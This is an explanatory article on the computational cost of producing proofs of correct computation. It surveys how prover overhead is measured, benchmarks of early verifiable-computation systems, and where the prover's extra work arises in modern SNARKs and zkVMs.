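# Prover overhead: what it costs to prove that a computation was done correctly

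## What a proof of correct computation is, and how its cost is counted

A proof of correct computation is a short piece of data that comes with a program's output and lets anyone check, with little work, that the program really gives that output. A client sends a program and an input to a machine it does not control, such as a rented server, and the machine returns an output and a proof. The *prover*, here the machine, runs the program and makes the proof, and nobody has to trust it. The *verifier* checks the proof and is often the client, but may be a stranger years later. Blockchain projects already pay for such proofs, and the same method could in principle let an AI developer show which model produced an answer.

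The obstacle is that making the proof takes far more computing resources than running the program. The ratio between the two is the *prover overhead*. Published figures for it differ by factors of up to a million, partly because the proof systems differ and partly because people count different things.

*Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg) compares proofs with three other options for a client who distrusts a server. Running the program on several machines and comparing the answers works only if the machines fail independently, and machines in a cloud often share the same hardware and software. Rechecking a small sample of answers catches only frequent errors. Trusted hardware requires the client to trust a manufacturer's chip. A proof avoids these assumptions, since the verifier needs to know only the program, the input (or a digital fingerprint of it)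 and the claimed output.

### From a program to a proof

For example, a small program might square a number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 97, doing this three times, each time using the previous result. Starting from 3, it gets 10, then 4 (the remainder of 101), then 17. The prover claims that input 3 gives output 17.

The list 3, 10, 4, 17 is the *execution trace*, the record of every intermediate value. The remainders modulo 97 form a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without ever leaving the set. Most proof systems compute in such a field, with a far larger prime than 97. Each step of the program gives one *constraint*, an equation over the field that holds when the step is correct. Here, with the values of the trace written s₀ to s₃, the equation is

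sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ² − 1 = 0 (modulo 97).

If the prover claims 18 instead of 17, no list that starts with 3 and ends with 18 satisfies all three equations.

The prover could send the trace, and the verifier could check every equation. This is a valid proof, but checking it takes as much work as running the program. Checking only a few random steps would take less work, but it would almost certainly miss a cheating prover who broke a single equation in a run of a billion steps.

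The solution is to encode the trace so that one wrong step shows up at nearly every point of the encoding. In outline, the left-hand side of each constraint is treated as an error, and an honest trace of n steps has n errors that are all zero. A polynomial E of degree at most n − 1 is then drawn through these errors. If every error is zero, E is zero everywhere. If any error is nonzero, E has at most n − 1 zeros in the whole field, so its value at a randomly chosen point r is almost certainly nonzero, which reveals the false trace. In the toy program, a false trace would go undetected at no more than 2 of the 97 points. For a billion steps in a field of about 2^128 elements, the chance of missing a false trace is below 1 in 2^98.

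The verifier still has to get the value of E(r) from a prover who may lie. A prover who knows r in advance can also build a false trace for which E(r) = 0, so the protocols depend on what Walfish and Blumberg call "the element of surprise". One remedy is a *commitment*. Before anyone picks r, the prover sends a short value, commonly computed with a cryptographic hash function, that fixes the entire encoded trace. After that, the prover's answers about the encoding must agree with the commitment.

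In most deployed systems, the prover computes r by hashing its own commitment, so it cannot choose r freely and the exchange shrinks to one message from the prover to the verifier. The result is a *SNARK*, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Its guarantee, called *soundness*, is that a false claim passes only with negligible probability. "Argument" means that this guarantee holds only against a cheater with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that the prover must possess the data it claims to have.

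Soundness covers only the claim being proved. If a program has a bug, a proof that it was run correctly is worth little, as Georgetown University computer scientist Justin Thaler points out in *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, written for a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Short proofs and private proofs

Suppose the prover wants to show that it knows a starting number that leads to 17, without revealing that the number is 3. It needs a *zero-knowledge* proof, which reveals nothing about the prover's secret data. Zero knowledge is separate from succinctness, which means that the proof is short and quick to check, and a proof can have either property without the other.

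a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* criticizes the routine use of "ZK proof" for proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge. "ZK-rollups", services that process blockchain transactions in bulk and post a proof of the result, typically have no zero knowledge. Neither do many *zkVMs*, systems that prove the execution of any program compiled for a given processor instruction set. According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, from March 2026, most zkVMs get real zero knowledge only by wrapping their proof inside a second one that takes a lot of computation to produce.

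Hiding the data need not add much overhead, though. The same post reports that making Jolt, the firm's own zkVM, zero-knowledge added about 3 KB to the proof and essentially no prover time. That is the developer's own figure for a single system, but it suggests that the prover's enormous overhead comes from something other than secrecy.

Many researchers call a proof succinct only if its length and checking time grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the program's running time. a16z crypto argues for a looser definition that includes any proof that grows more slowly than the trivial one, where the prover sends the verifier all its data to check directly.

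### Counting the overhead

Ordinary execution of a program, with no proof, is *native execution*. The overhead is then

prover overhead = cost of running the prover ÷ cost of native execution.

a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance*, an earlier piece by Thaler, uses the ratio in this sense, and his later post on zkVMs counts both costs in processor cycles. Cycles measure work. Readers, however, usually care about how long they have to wait or what they have to pay, and those ratios can come out very differently.

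A program that runs for one second on one core of a 3 GHz processor uses 3 billion cycles. The table gives the time to prove that run at four overheads, on one identical core and on 1,000 of them. The 1,000-core times assume that the work divides perfectly, which is optimistic.

| Overhead (in work) | Cycles to prove | Time on 1 core | Time on 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 750 billion | 4 min 10 s | 0.25 s |
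| 10,000 | 30 trillion | 2 h 47 min | 10 s |
| 100,000 | 300 trillion | 27 h 47 min | 1 min 40 s |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 trillion | 11.6 days | 16 min 40 s |

The two time columns describe the same amount of work. A thousand cores for ten seconds is 10,000 core-seconds, exactly what one core does in 2 hours and 47 minutes, and someone has to pay for all of it. The first row is the one to be wary of. On 1,000 cores the proof is ready in a quarter of the time that the program itself needed on one, so a vendor could truthfully advertise proving "faster than execution" while doing 250 times the work. (Real provers also split less neatly than this. How well the work parallelises depends on the proof system.)

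Energy use depends on the total work, not the waiting time. If each core draws an illustrative 10 watts, one second of native execution on one core uses 10 joules. Proving it at an overhead of one million uses 10 million joules, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, whether the job occupies one core for eleven days or a thousand cores for a quarter of an hour.

Overhead is harder to measure in money, because the same arithmetic costs different amounts on different machines. In 2025 a16z crypto analyzed a popular claim that proving all activity on Ethereum, a large blockchain, costs under a million dollars a year. An Ethereum node, a computer that re-executes every transaction, performs only about $25 worth of computing a year, so the claim would allow proving to cost up to 40,000 times as much as the computation itself. The same post estimated the overhead of zkVMs in processor cycles at close to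 a million times. Both figures can be right, because graphics processors (GPUs) do suitable arithmetic more cheaply than ordinary processors, and engineers write special components, *precompiles*, for the few operations that dominate Ethereum's workload. By the post's estimate, these together can easily make a prover 50 times faster than a plain one, which is more than enough to explain the roughly 25-fold gap between the two figures.

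Memory, by contrast, is a threshold, because a machine without enough of it cannot make the proof. a16z crypto estimated that a one-second program performs perhaps a billion basic operations, and that each becomes well over a hundred field operations in the form that the proof system accepts. A prover that stores several field elements for each field operation could need tens or hundreds of terabytes, while a phone has perhaps one or two gigabytes to spare for the job. Provers avoid needing terabytes by cutting the run into pieces, proving each piece, and then proving that all of those proofs pass verification, a technique called *recursion*.

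Prover overhead depends on the native baseline as well as on the prover. For their survey of the early systems, Walfish and Blumberg timed native multiplication of two 128×128 matrices. It took 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and 103 milliseconds with a library that keeps every digit exactly. The same prover's overhead is about 29 times lower when measured against the slower baseline. Walfish and Blumberg measure prover overhead against the faster one, which is the stricter choice.

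### Proof size, checking time and security level

Prover overhead means little without the proof size and verification time, even when its unit is stated and its baseline is fair. A prover can bring its overhead down to about 1 by sending the bare execution trace and leaving all the work to the verifier. a16z crypto points out that any prover target is trivial to meet if there is no upper limit on proof size or verification time. Its own performance goals therefore include limits on both, in most cases 256 KB and 16 milliseconds.

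Security is the third thing a prover can trade for speed. The *security level* expresses the work needed to forge a proof as a power of two, so 80 bits means about 2^80 steps. a16z crypto's *SNARK Security and Performance* gives an example at 80 bits. An attacker who performs 2^70 hash evaluations has about a one in a thousand (2^−10) chance of success. If the attempt costs $100,000 and a forged proof is worth $200 million, the attack returns about $200,000 on average, twice the outlay. At 100 bits, the same attack would return about 19 cents on average. The $100,000 is hypothetical, and the post estimates that this many evaluations on GPUs would actually cost a few million dollars. However, Bitcoin's miners together were performing 2^80 evaluations of their own hash function about every two hours.

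The post also gives the settings of a deployed system built by StarkWare, which show how directly these quantities trade off against one another. Before committing to its data, the prover adds redundancy by storing 16 values for every original one. The verifier then inspects the result at 12 random places. StarkWare conjectured that each inspection contributes 4 bits of security (the base-2 logarithm of 16), or 48 bits in all. A puzzle that the prover must solve first adds another 32 bits, for a total of 80.

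If the engineers store 4 values instead of 16, the prover becomes about four times faster, but each inspection adds only 2 bits of security. To keep security at 80 bits, the verifier has to make 24 inspections instead of 12, which roughly doubles that part of the proof and the work of checking it. If the verifier still makes 12, security drops to 56 bits. A benchmark of prover time alone would show a fourfold improvement in both cases.

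A usable target therefore has to fix several quantities. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) sets such a target for the Ethereum Foundation, which wants the network's computers to check proofs of each block of transactions instead of re-executing it. To count as "realtime", proving must take no more than 10 seconds for 99% of blocks, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts. The proof must have 128 bits of security and be no larger than 300 KiB, though 100 bits is acceptable in the first months of deployment.

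The security level is the hardest of these numbers to determine because it often depends on unproven conjectures. For StarkWare's settings, mathematicians could prove less than half of the conjectured 48 bits. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reported that researchers had since disproved several such conjectures, so that an advertised 100 bits "might actually be 80". In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) wrote that deployed systems aim for 128 bits but fully guarantee that level only if the remaining conjectures hold.

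More security usually means a larger proof, so the Foundation's milestones for 2026 cover both. The targets are 100 *provable* bits of security in at most 600 KiB by the end of May, and 128 in at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) restated these milestones in February.

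## The first working systems and their measured costs

Until about 2007, nobody could run a proof system of this kind on a real program. Complexity theorists had shown in the 1990s that a prover can encode a proof so that the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits of it, a number later reduced to three. Such an encoding is called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. The theorem limits how much the verifier has to read, but the prover still had to write too much for the method to be practical.

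*Resolving the conflict between generality and plausibility in verified computation*, by Setty, Braun and colleagues, starts from a textbook PCP that consists of weighted sums. For every possible choice of weights, the proof contains the weighted sum of the values in the execution trace. It does the same for the products of all pairs of values. The toy trace 3, 10, 4, 17, computed modulo 97, has four values and so 16 products. These can be weighted in 97^16 ways, so a proof of three steps of arithmetic has about 6 × 10^31 entries.

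Shorter PCPs exist, but Setty and colleagues judged their constant factors prohibitive. The Pepper Project (2012), the research group around Walfish and Blumberg, estimated that verifying the product of two 400×400 matrices with a naive PCP would take 500 trillion CPU-years. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover over many rounds, were also impractical because the prover needed exponential time.

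### From theory to running code

In 2007, Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed that the prover never has to write out the table of weighted sums, because it can compute any entry on request from the trace and its products. In their protocol, the prover first commits to the whole table by answering one encrypted query. The verifier then requests specific entries and checks that they agree with the commitment. Pepper, Ginger and Zaatar, all from the Pepper Project, refine this protocol.

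A year later, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published an interactive proof whose prover does far less work. The verifier starts from the claimed output and works backwards through the computation, one layer at a time, until it reaches a claim about the input that it can check alone. The protocol needs no cryptography. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler turned it into a system known as CMT, and both Thaler's later protocol and the Pepper Project's Allspice build on CMT.

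Rosario Gennaro and colleagues found another way to keep the prover from preparing its answers. The verifier encrypts its queries in advance, and the prover answers them without learning their contents, so the verifier can reuse them. Pinocchio and TinyRAM work this way.

Zaatar's prover is much faster than Ginger's because it uses a more compact encoding of the computation. Ginger's general-purpose prover answers queries using a list of all variables and all their pairwise products. A program that groups 20 data points, each with 128 coordinates, into clusters has about a million variables in Ginger's encoding, so the list has about a trillion entries. Zaatar's encoding needs about 6 million. Vu, Setty and colleagues estimated in *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation* that Ginger's prover would take 15 years for this program, and measured 8.7 minutes for Zaatar's.

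That was still a long time for a program that runs in a fraction of a second. Setty and colleagues had timed a slightly earlier version of Zaatar at 12.8 minutes, against 51.6 milliseconds for native execution, so proving took about 15,000 times as much processor time. With the same prover and machine, the ratio was about 700 for finding the roots of a polynomial and about 1.2 million for finding the longest common subsequence of two strings.

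Part of the reason is that additions and multiplications translate directly into constraints, while each less-than comparison needs many constraints. The root-finding program also uses a multi-precision library to work with fractions, which slows its native run (0.8 seconds) and probably helps make its overhead look small.

Setty and colleagues also spread the prover over up to 60 processor cores, and the waiting time fell almost in proportion to the number of cores. Adding GPUs cut it by only about another 20%.

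### Eight systems on the same machines

Each team had published results for its own choice of programs, hardware and baseline. Walfish and Blumberg's survey, which first circulated in 2013, removed most of these differences. Members of their group re-implemented eight systems: Pepper, Ginger, Zaatar, Pinocchio, CMT, Allspice, Thaler's protocol and TinyRAM. They ran each system on identical 2.7 GHz Intel servers, with the prover and verifier on separate machines. One benchmark was the product of two 128×128 matrices of 64-bit numbers, and the other was the clustering task. The survey counts only processor time and divides the prover's time by that of a native C program.

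Walfish and Blumberg described the provers as having "terrible overhead" and plotted the resulting overheads on a logarithmic axis that runs up to 10^13. They extrapolated the values for TinyRAM, which could handle only much shorter programs on the hardware of the day. In a separate chart of verification costs, they also extrapolated the value for the unrefined 2007 protocol.

The group was comparing its own systems with other people's. Walfish and Blumberg disclose in the longer preprint that the group's version of TinyRAM produced circuits twice as large as those TinyRAM's inventors had optimized by hand. A factor of two changes little on a chart that spans so many powers of ten.

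The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. The survey's prover chart uses the floating-point baseline, which is about 29 times faster than the multi-precision one. Vu and colleagues had used the slower baseline for a similar product with 32-bit inputs, on an older machine where native execution took 139.4 milliseconds. The table uses their prover times to calculate the overhead against both baselines. The last column assumes that floating-point arithmetic would also have been 29 times faster on their machine.

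| Prover | Time for one product | Overhead, multi-precision baseline | Overhead, floating-point baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger (estimated) | 34.8 hours | 900,000 | 26 million |
| Zaatar | 17.1 minutes | 7,400 | 220,000 |
| CMT | 14.3 minutes | 6,200 | 180,000 |
| Allspice | 8.4 minutes | 3,600 | 110,000 |

### The price of generality

The provers with the lowest overhead in the survey support the fewest programs. For some very regular circuits, made of many similar blocks side by side, Thaler's prover did only 10 to 100 times the work of native execution, depending on the baseline. CMT is also limited to such circuits, and it cannot handle comparisons like "less than". Zaatar and Pinocchio support any program without side effects, as long as the maximum number of iterations of each loop is known at compile time.

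TinyRAM accepts all of C. It compiles the program for a simple processor and then proves that the processor executed every step correctly, which is also how today's zkVMs work. For the same program, its circuits are orders of magnitude larger than those of Zaatar or Pinocchio, and the prover's work grows with them.

Some of this overhead was avoidable. Pantry, an extension of Zaatar and Pinocchio, gave programs access to memory, but each access took tens of thousands of times as much work as a basic arithmetic operation because Pantry turned it into a cryptographic hash. Its successor, Buffet, adopted TinyRAM's more efficient way of checking memory and also handled loops more efficiently. It supports nearly all of C, excluding function pointers and "goto", with overhead orders of magnitude lower than that of Pantry or TinyRAM. Walfish and Blumberg considered it the best mix of performance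 and generality at the time. Their charts omit both Pantry and Buffet because matrix multiplication and clustering don't use the features these systems added.

### Setup costs and the cross-over point

A client who outsources work to save effort also has to look at the verifier's own costs. In most of these systems, the verifier does some setup work for each program before the first run, mainly preparing its queries. After that, it saves a little every time that checking a result takes less work than computing it. The *cross-over point* is the number of runs at which these savings have paid for the setup:

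cross-over point = setup cost ÷ (native cost per run − checking cost per run).

With Ginger, the verifier needed 14 milliseconds to check a matrix product that took 103 milliseconds to compute exactly, so it saved 89 milliseconds per product. Its setup took about a day, so it had to check a little under a million products to recover that time.

The table gives the survey's figures for the multi-precision baseline. The cross-over points are extrapolations, and the one for Allspice comes from Vu and colleagues, who used an older machine.

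| System | Programs it suits | Setup cost | Checking one product | Cross-over point (products) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | regular circuits | none | 12 ms | 1 |
| CMT | regular circuits | none | 36 ms | 1 |
| Allspice | few conditional statements | low | 35 ms | 47 |
| Zaatar | no side effects | medium | 26 ms | thousands |
| Pinocchio | no side effects | medium | 10 ms | thousands |
| Ginger | few conditional statements | medium | 14 ms | 980,000 |
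| TinyRAM (extrapolated) | all of C | high | 10 ms | 265 million |

TinyRAM's setup would have taken about nine months, but its later version can reuse the setup for every program that runs for the same number of steps. Pinocchio can reuse its setup for all future runs of one program. Zaatar's client has to collect thousands of inputs before verifying them as a single batch.

None of these systems has a cross-over point against the floating-point baseline. Native execution took 3.5 milliseconds and the fastest check took 10, so the client lost time on every product. Walfish and Blumberg say that papers reporting a saving for the verifier, including several of their own, "choose very expensive baselines". Larger matrices would help the verifier, because checking time grows with the square of the matrix's width and multiplication time with its cube. If both scaled exactly this way, Pinocchio's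 verifier would take as long as native execution at a width of about 370, but the prover would then have more than 20 times as much multiplication to prove.

The Pepper Project's *Summary of performance* puts the typical cross-over point for general programs at tens or hundreds of thousands of runs. It also notes that the prover must hold a record of the entire computation in memory. This memory requirement and the processor time limited every system in the field to programs of several million steps, which an ordinary processor finishes in milliseconds.

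### When does outsourcing pay at all?

A cross-over point does not measure how much work the prover does. In Vu and colleagues' measurements, a client using Zaatar broke even at 4,400 matrix products, which it could have computed itself in about ten minutes. The prover would spend 52 days of processor time on the proofs, and the two machines would exchange 6.8 gigabytes of data.

Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, proposed a stricter test that charges for everything. Outsourcing pays only if

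V + P + S < F,

where V is the cost of checking, P the cost of proving, S the cost of setup and F the cost of native execution on hardware that the client trusts.

They concluded from the survey's chart that even the best general-purpose provers typically had an overhead of at least 10 million. To pass the test, such a prover would need computing power about 10 million times cheaper than the verifier's, and no cloud provider sells that. The Pepper Project gives a lower range on its website, between a thousand and a million, but does not name its baseline, which may account for much of the difference. An ordinary server would fail the test even with an overhead of a thousand.

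The team found one setting with a large enough price gap. Suppose a government needs a special chip and does not trust foreign factories, but its only domestic factory is decades behind. The old factory can make a slow verifier chip, and a modern factory abroad can make a fast prover chip. The verifier then catches any wrong result, whether from a defect or from sabotage. Under the team's scaling rules, energy per operation falls with the cube of transistor size and chip area with the square. Going from 350 nanometres to 7 therefore cuts energy by a factor of 125,000 and area by 2,500, a combined factor of about 300 million. In their conference talk, Wahby and colleagues put the prover's advantage at 10^8.

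Giraffe combines this gap with a protocol from the CMT family that needs very little computation. It proves many copies of the same small computation on different inputs. The setup cost depends only on the size of one copy, so its share of the total falls as copies are added. With enough copies, the prover does only about ten times the work of evaluating the circuit. The cost figures for Zebra, an earlier design for such chips, excluded setup by assuming that someone would deliver hard drives full of precomputed data every day.

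With all three costs included, Wahby and colleagues found that Giraffe used less energy than native execution on the trusted chip when it ran at least about 30 copies. With more copies, it used roughly three to five times less. Proving accounted for at most a few percent of the energy used, and the slow verifier used nearly all the rest. An image-matching program also broke even at about 30 parallel searches.

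These results come from detailed simulations and cost models, since nobody manufactured the chips. The energy figures leave out the chips' control circuitry, whose energy use the team expected to be negligible but had not confirmed. When the model includes manufacturing costs, Giraffe does less well, and in some configurations it does worse than native execution. It also needs computations that have many identical parts and consist mostly of additions and multiplications. Giraffe makes outsourcing worthwhile only "sometimes", according to the slides, and for most programs it was still not worthwhile.

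### Verdict and forecast

In 2017, Wahby and colleagues still called the absolute cost of verifiability very high. They saw no fundamental progress in six years on the range of programs that such systems could handle efficiently.

Walfish and Blumberg described the systems in their survey as "basically toys". They called them nearly practical mainly by comparison with how much computation the theory used to require. The uses they suggested were computers on satellites, where a wrong result may matter more than the overhead, and large cloud jobs that run one program on many inputs when many processors are idle. They estimated that the prototypes were a few orders of magnitude away from plausible use in the cloud, and thought the gap might close in a few years if improvement continued at the same pace.

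## Where the prover's extra work comes from

Running the program is the smallest part of a prover's work. Most of the work is converting the record of the run into a form that a verifier can check at a few random points.

The earlier toy program squares a number and adds 1 at every step. In this example, it uses a large prime in place of 97 and runs for n = 2^20 steps, or about a million. The table lists the stages for a prover that commits with a hash function, and how the work in each stage grows with the length of the run.

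| Stage | Dominant operation | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the trace | ordinary execution, writing to memory | n |
| Translating into constraints | field additions and multiplications | n × constraints per step |
| Encoding as polynomials | Fourier transforms over the field | n log n |
| Committing | hashing | n |
| Answering challenges | field multiplications, more hashing | n or n log n |
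| Recursion | proving that hashes are correct | number of pieces |

Recording the trace takes little work here, because each step produces one number. A zkVM has to record much more, such as the instruction and the registers it uses. *SoK* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a zkVM into three layers. The instruction set determines what the trace contains, the virtual machine organizes the constraints into modules, and the proving layer turns everything into algebra and makes the proof. A zkVM must also prove that every read from memory returns the value last written there. The Ethereum Foundation, in its guidelines for documenting zkVMs, asks developers which extra argument they use for this.

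Translation is cheap for the squaring program too, since it already consists of field arithmetic. Most real programs do other things.

### A 32-bit XOR

XOR compares two words bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. A processor does this for 32 bits in one instruction. A prime field only has addition and multiplication modulo a prime, so the prover has to split both words into bits.

For single bits a and b,

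a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

This works only if a and b really are 0 or 1, and a cheating prover could put any field element there. Each bit x therefore needs its own constraint, x(x − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Two words have 64 bits, so there are 64 of these checks, and the formula adds 32 products. A few more equations tie the bits to the original words and assemble the output, but they need only additions and multiplications by fixed powers of two. One processor instruction has become 96 multiplications, plus 64 extra values that the prover must encode and commit to. (This assumes a prime above 2^32. Provers with smaller primes store each word in several pieces.)

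A lookup table avoids most of this. The table has 65,536 rows, one for every pair of bytes, and each row contains the pair and its XOR. The prover splits each word into four bytes and shows that four triples (a, b, c) appear in the table. The prover doesn't need bit checks because the table contains only bytes.

To prove that the triples appear there, the prover first condenses each triple into one number v = a + βb + β²c, where β is a random challenge. It does the same for each row of the table, which gives numbers t. It then shows that, at a random point r,

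Σ 1/(r − vᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(r − tⱼ),

where the left sum runs over all lookups, the right sum over all rows, and mⱼ counts how often the program used row j. If some triple is missing from the table, the left side contains a fraction that nothing on the right can cancel, and the equation fails for almost every r.

Each lookup takes about three multiplications, so a 32-bit XOR takes about 12 instead of 96. The prover commits to 12 bytes and four reciprocals, or 16 values instead of 64. It also has to process the table's 65,536 rows, which makes lookups wasteful for a single XOR but adds little work per XOR when there are a million.

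The binary field has only two elements, 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so addition is XOR. A 32-bit XOR therefore needs no checks and no products. (The verifier still draws its challenges from a much larger field that contains this one, because it would catch few cheaters by choosing randomly between two elements.) But adding two 32-bit integers takes about 32 products, one for each carry, and multiplying them by the school method takes about a thousand. In a large prime field, each is a single operation followed by a check that the result fits into 32 bits.

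The choice of field therefore depends on the program. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 mostly shuffle bits, and Ron Rothblum, a cryptographer at the proving company Succinct, describes them as the worst case for prime fields.

### Encoding and committing

The prover next interpolates a polynomial through the 2^20 values of the trace and evaluates it at more than 2^20 points. These evaluations are the encoding of the trace. The *rate* ρ is the length of the trace divided by the length of the encoding, so at ρ = 1/4 the encoding has 2^22 values.

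The naive method would take about n² multiplications, or a trillion. A fast Fourier transform of size N takes about (N/2) log₂ N. The prover does one of size 2^20 to find the polynomial's coefficients and one of size 2^22 to evaluate it. Together they take 57 million multiplications, or 54 per step of the program.

The logarithm makes little difference in practice. If the program runs twice as long, the count rises from 54 to 56.5 per step. Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* reports that doubling the size of the largest test program multiplied proving time by 1.7 to 2.0 in the four systems that completed both runs. This is a vendor's benchmark, and it includes a prover from the vendor's own side.

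The prover usually commits to the encoded values by building a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until a single hash is left. For 2^22 values, this takes about 8.4 million hashes, or eight per step of the computation.

Suppose a native step takes 10 processor cycles, a field multiplication 5 and a hash 500. Encoding adds 270 cycles per step, 27 times as many as the native step takes, and hashing adds 4,000, or 400 times as many. These figures are for a program that suits the field perfectly and a trace with a single column. Wider traces need less hashing per value, because the prover can hash a whole row at once, but they also contain much more data.

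Other provers commit with elliptic curves. Their commitment is a sum of n fixed points on a curve, each multiplied by one value of the trace. The usual algorithm cuts each value into chunks and does one addition of points per chunk. With 16-bit chunks, a 256-bit value takes 16 additions, and each addition requires about a dozen multiplications of 256-bit numbers. A value below 2^16 takes only one addition. The total number of additions grows slightly more slowly than n, because longer sums allow larger chunks.

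Committing to small values takes far less work than committing to large ones. According to a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments*, committing to data is a key bottleneck. The firm's lookup method, Lasso, and its zkVM, Jolt, are designed to reduce both the number of committed values and their size.

### Answering the verifier's challenges

Once the data is fixed, the prover has to show that every constraint holds. One way is to combine the constraints into a single polynomial that is zero at all n steps of an honest trace. That polynomial is then divisible by the polynomial that is zero at exactly those n points. The prover computes the quotient, encodes it and commits to it, which requires another round of Fourier transforms and hashing.

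The *sum-check protocol* does the same job without Fourier transforms. It proves the value of a large sum, here the sum of the constraint errors, each multiplied by a random weight. If any error is nonzero, the total is almost certainly nonzero.

For example, let f(0,0) = 5, f(0,1) = 8, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 6, modulo 97. The prover claims that these four values add up to 21.

1. The prover adds up the numbers with first coordinate 0, which gives 13, and those with first coordinate 1, which gives 8. It sends the line through these two sums, p(x) = 13 − 5x.
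2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 21 and picks a random number, say 10. The claim is now that the numbers "at x = 10" add up to p(10) = 60.
3. The prover extends f along straight lines to x = 10 and gets two numbers, 72 and 85. Their sum is indeed 60 modulo 97.
4. The same procedure reduces these two numbers to one. If the verifier picks 3, the remaining claim is f(10,3) = 14, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.

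Every round halves the list, and computing each new number takes one multiplication. A list of a million numbers therefore needs about a million multiplications. Real constraints multiply several lists together, which raises the count.

As commitments required less computation, this stage became a larger share of the prover's work. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, call the prover's part of it a concrete bottleneck. They use fewer multiplications for products of many polynomials and exploit the fact that the numbers in a zkVM's trace usually fit into 32 or 64 bits. In Jolt, one part of the protocol became more than ten times faster and another became 1.7 to 2.2 times faster.

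A hash-based prover must also show that the committed data encode a polynomial. It uses a random challenge to fold the encoding to half its length, commits to the result, and repeats. For a single column, this roughly doubles the hashing. The verifier then picks random positions, called *queries*, and the prover reveals the values there along with the hashes that link them to each commitment. With 2^22 positions, the first commitment takes 22 hashes, the second takes 21, and so on, for a total of about 250 hashes, or 8 kilobytes, per query. Deployed systems reduce this total by folding several times between commitments.

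Queries cost the prover almost no time, since it has already computed all the hashes. What they lengthen is the proof.

### Proving that other proofs are valid

When a zkVM uses recursion to merge the proofs of a long run's pieces, it has to prove that the verifier ran correctly on those proofs. Checking a hash-based proof is mostly hashing. If a proof has 50 queries and each takes 250 hashes to check, the recursive prover has to prove about 12,500 hash evaluations for each proof it merges. Merging k pieces two at a time takes k − 1 merges, so this work grows linearly with the number of pieces.

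These hashes are the same bit-shuffling functions that are slow to prove over prime fields. Many designers replace them with functions such as Poseidon, which are made for the prover's field. Rothblum objects that such functions have had far less testing than SHA-256 and that their algebraic structure has repeatedly enabled attacks. These functions are also fast to prove only in the field they were designed for.

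Recursion can also shrink the final proof, for example by wrapping it in a small elliptic-curve proof. Some of these wrappers need a *trusted setup*, a preparatory step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) excludes wrappers that need a trusted setup from its definition of realtime proving, so the prover has to reach the size limit some other way. With Jolt, a16z crypto plans to prove long runs without recursion. Its *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* describes a prover that would process a run of any length in under 2 GB of memory.

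### The price of security and short proofs

The number of queries a verifier needs depends on how far a cheating prover's committed data are from a valid encoding. Suppose the data differ from every valid encoding in more than a fraction δ of positions. One random query misses all the differences with probability at most 1 − δ, and t independent queries miss them with probability at most (1 − δ)^t. Each query thus adds −log₂(1 − δ) bits of security.

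A larger δ means fewer queries. But the larger δ is, the harder it becomes to prove that the test works, and three limits matter in practice:

- Up to δ = (1 − ρ)/2, at most one valid encoding lies within reach of the committed data. The proofs of security are simplest here.
- Up to the *Johnson bound*, δ = 1 − √ρ, there may be several, but mathematicians can still prove that the test is secure.
- Up to *capacity*, δ = 1 − ρ, many designers simply assumed that it was.

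The next table gives the number of queries for 100 bits of security from queries alone, ignoring smaller losses.

| Rate ρ | Encoded values per trace value | Queries at (1 − ρ)/2 | Queries at Johnson bound | Queries at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 241 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 148 | 100 | 50 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 121 | 67 | 34 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 110 | 50 | 25 |

At the Johnson bound, lowering the rate from 1/2 to 1/16 cuts the number of queries from 200 to 50, but the prover has to encode and hash eight times as much data. StarkWare's settings involve the same trade-off.

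Security also depends on the size of the field, because a cheating prover's chance of being lucky with a random challenge is at least one over the number of field elements, however many queries the verifier makes. Provers that use small primes therefore take their challenges from an extension field, where each element consists of several ordinary ones. The Ethereum Foundation's security calculator, *soundcalc*, uses the example of what would happen if the zkVM RISC Zero replaced "Babybear⁴" with "Goldilocks³", which are extension fields of about 2^124 and 2^192 elements. The smaller field cannot reach 128 bits of security without an additional puzzle for the prover to solve, but every multiplication in the larger one involves more data.

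### What happened to the proximity-gap conjectures

The assumption about capacity concerned a shortcut that all these provers take. A trace has many columns, and testing each one separately would be expensive. The prover combines them with random weights and tests only the combination. This is safe if errors survive the mixing, meaning that a column far from every valid encoding almost always makes the combination far from every valid encoding as well. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, describe the property for two columns f and g. If enough of the combinations f + z·g are close to valid, then f and g must both be close themselves, up to some loss. (Reed–Solomon codes are the polynomial encodings that nearly all deployed hash-based provers use.)

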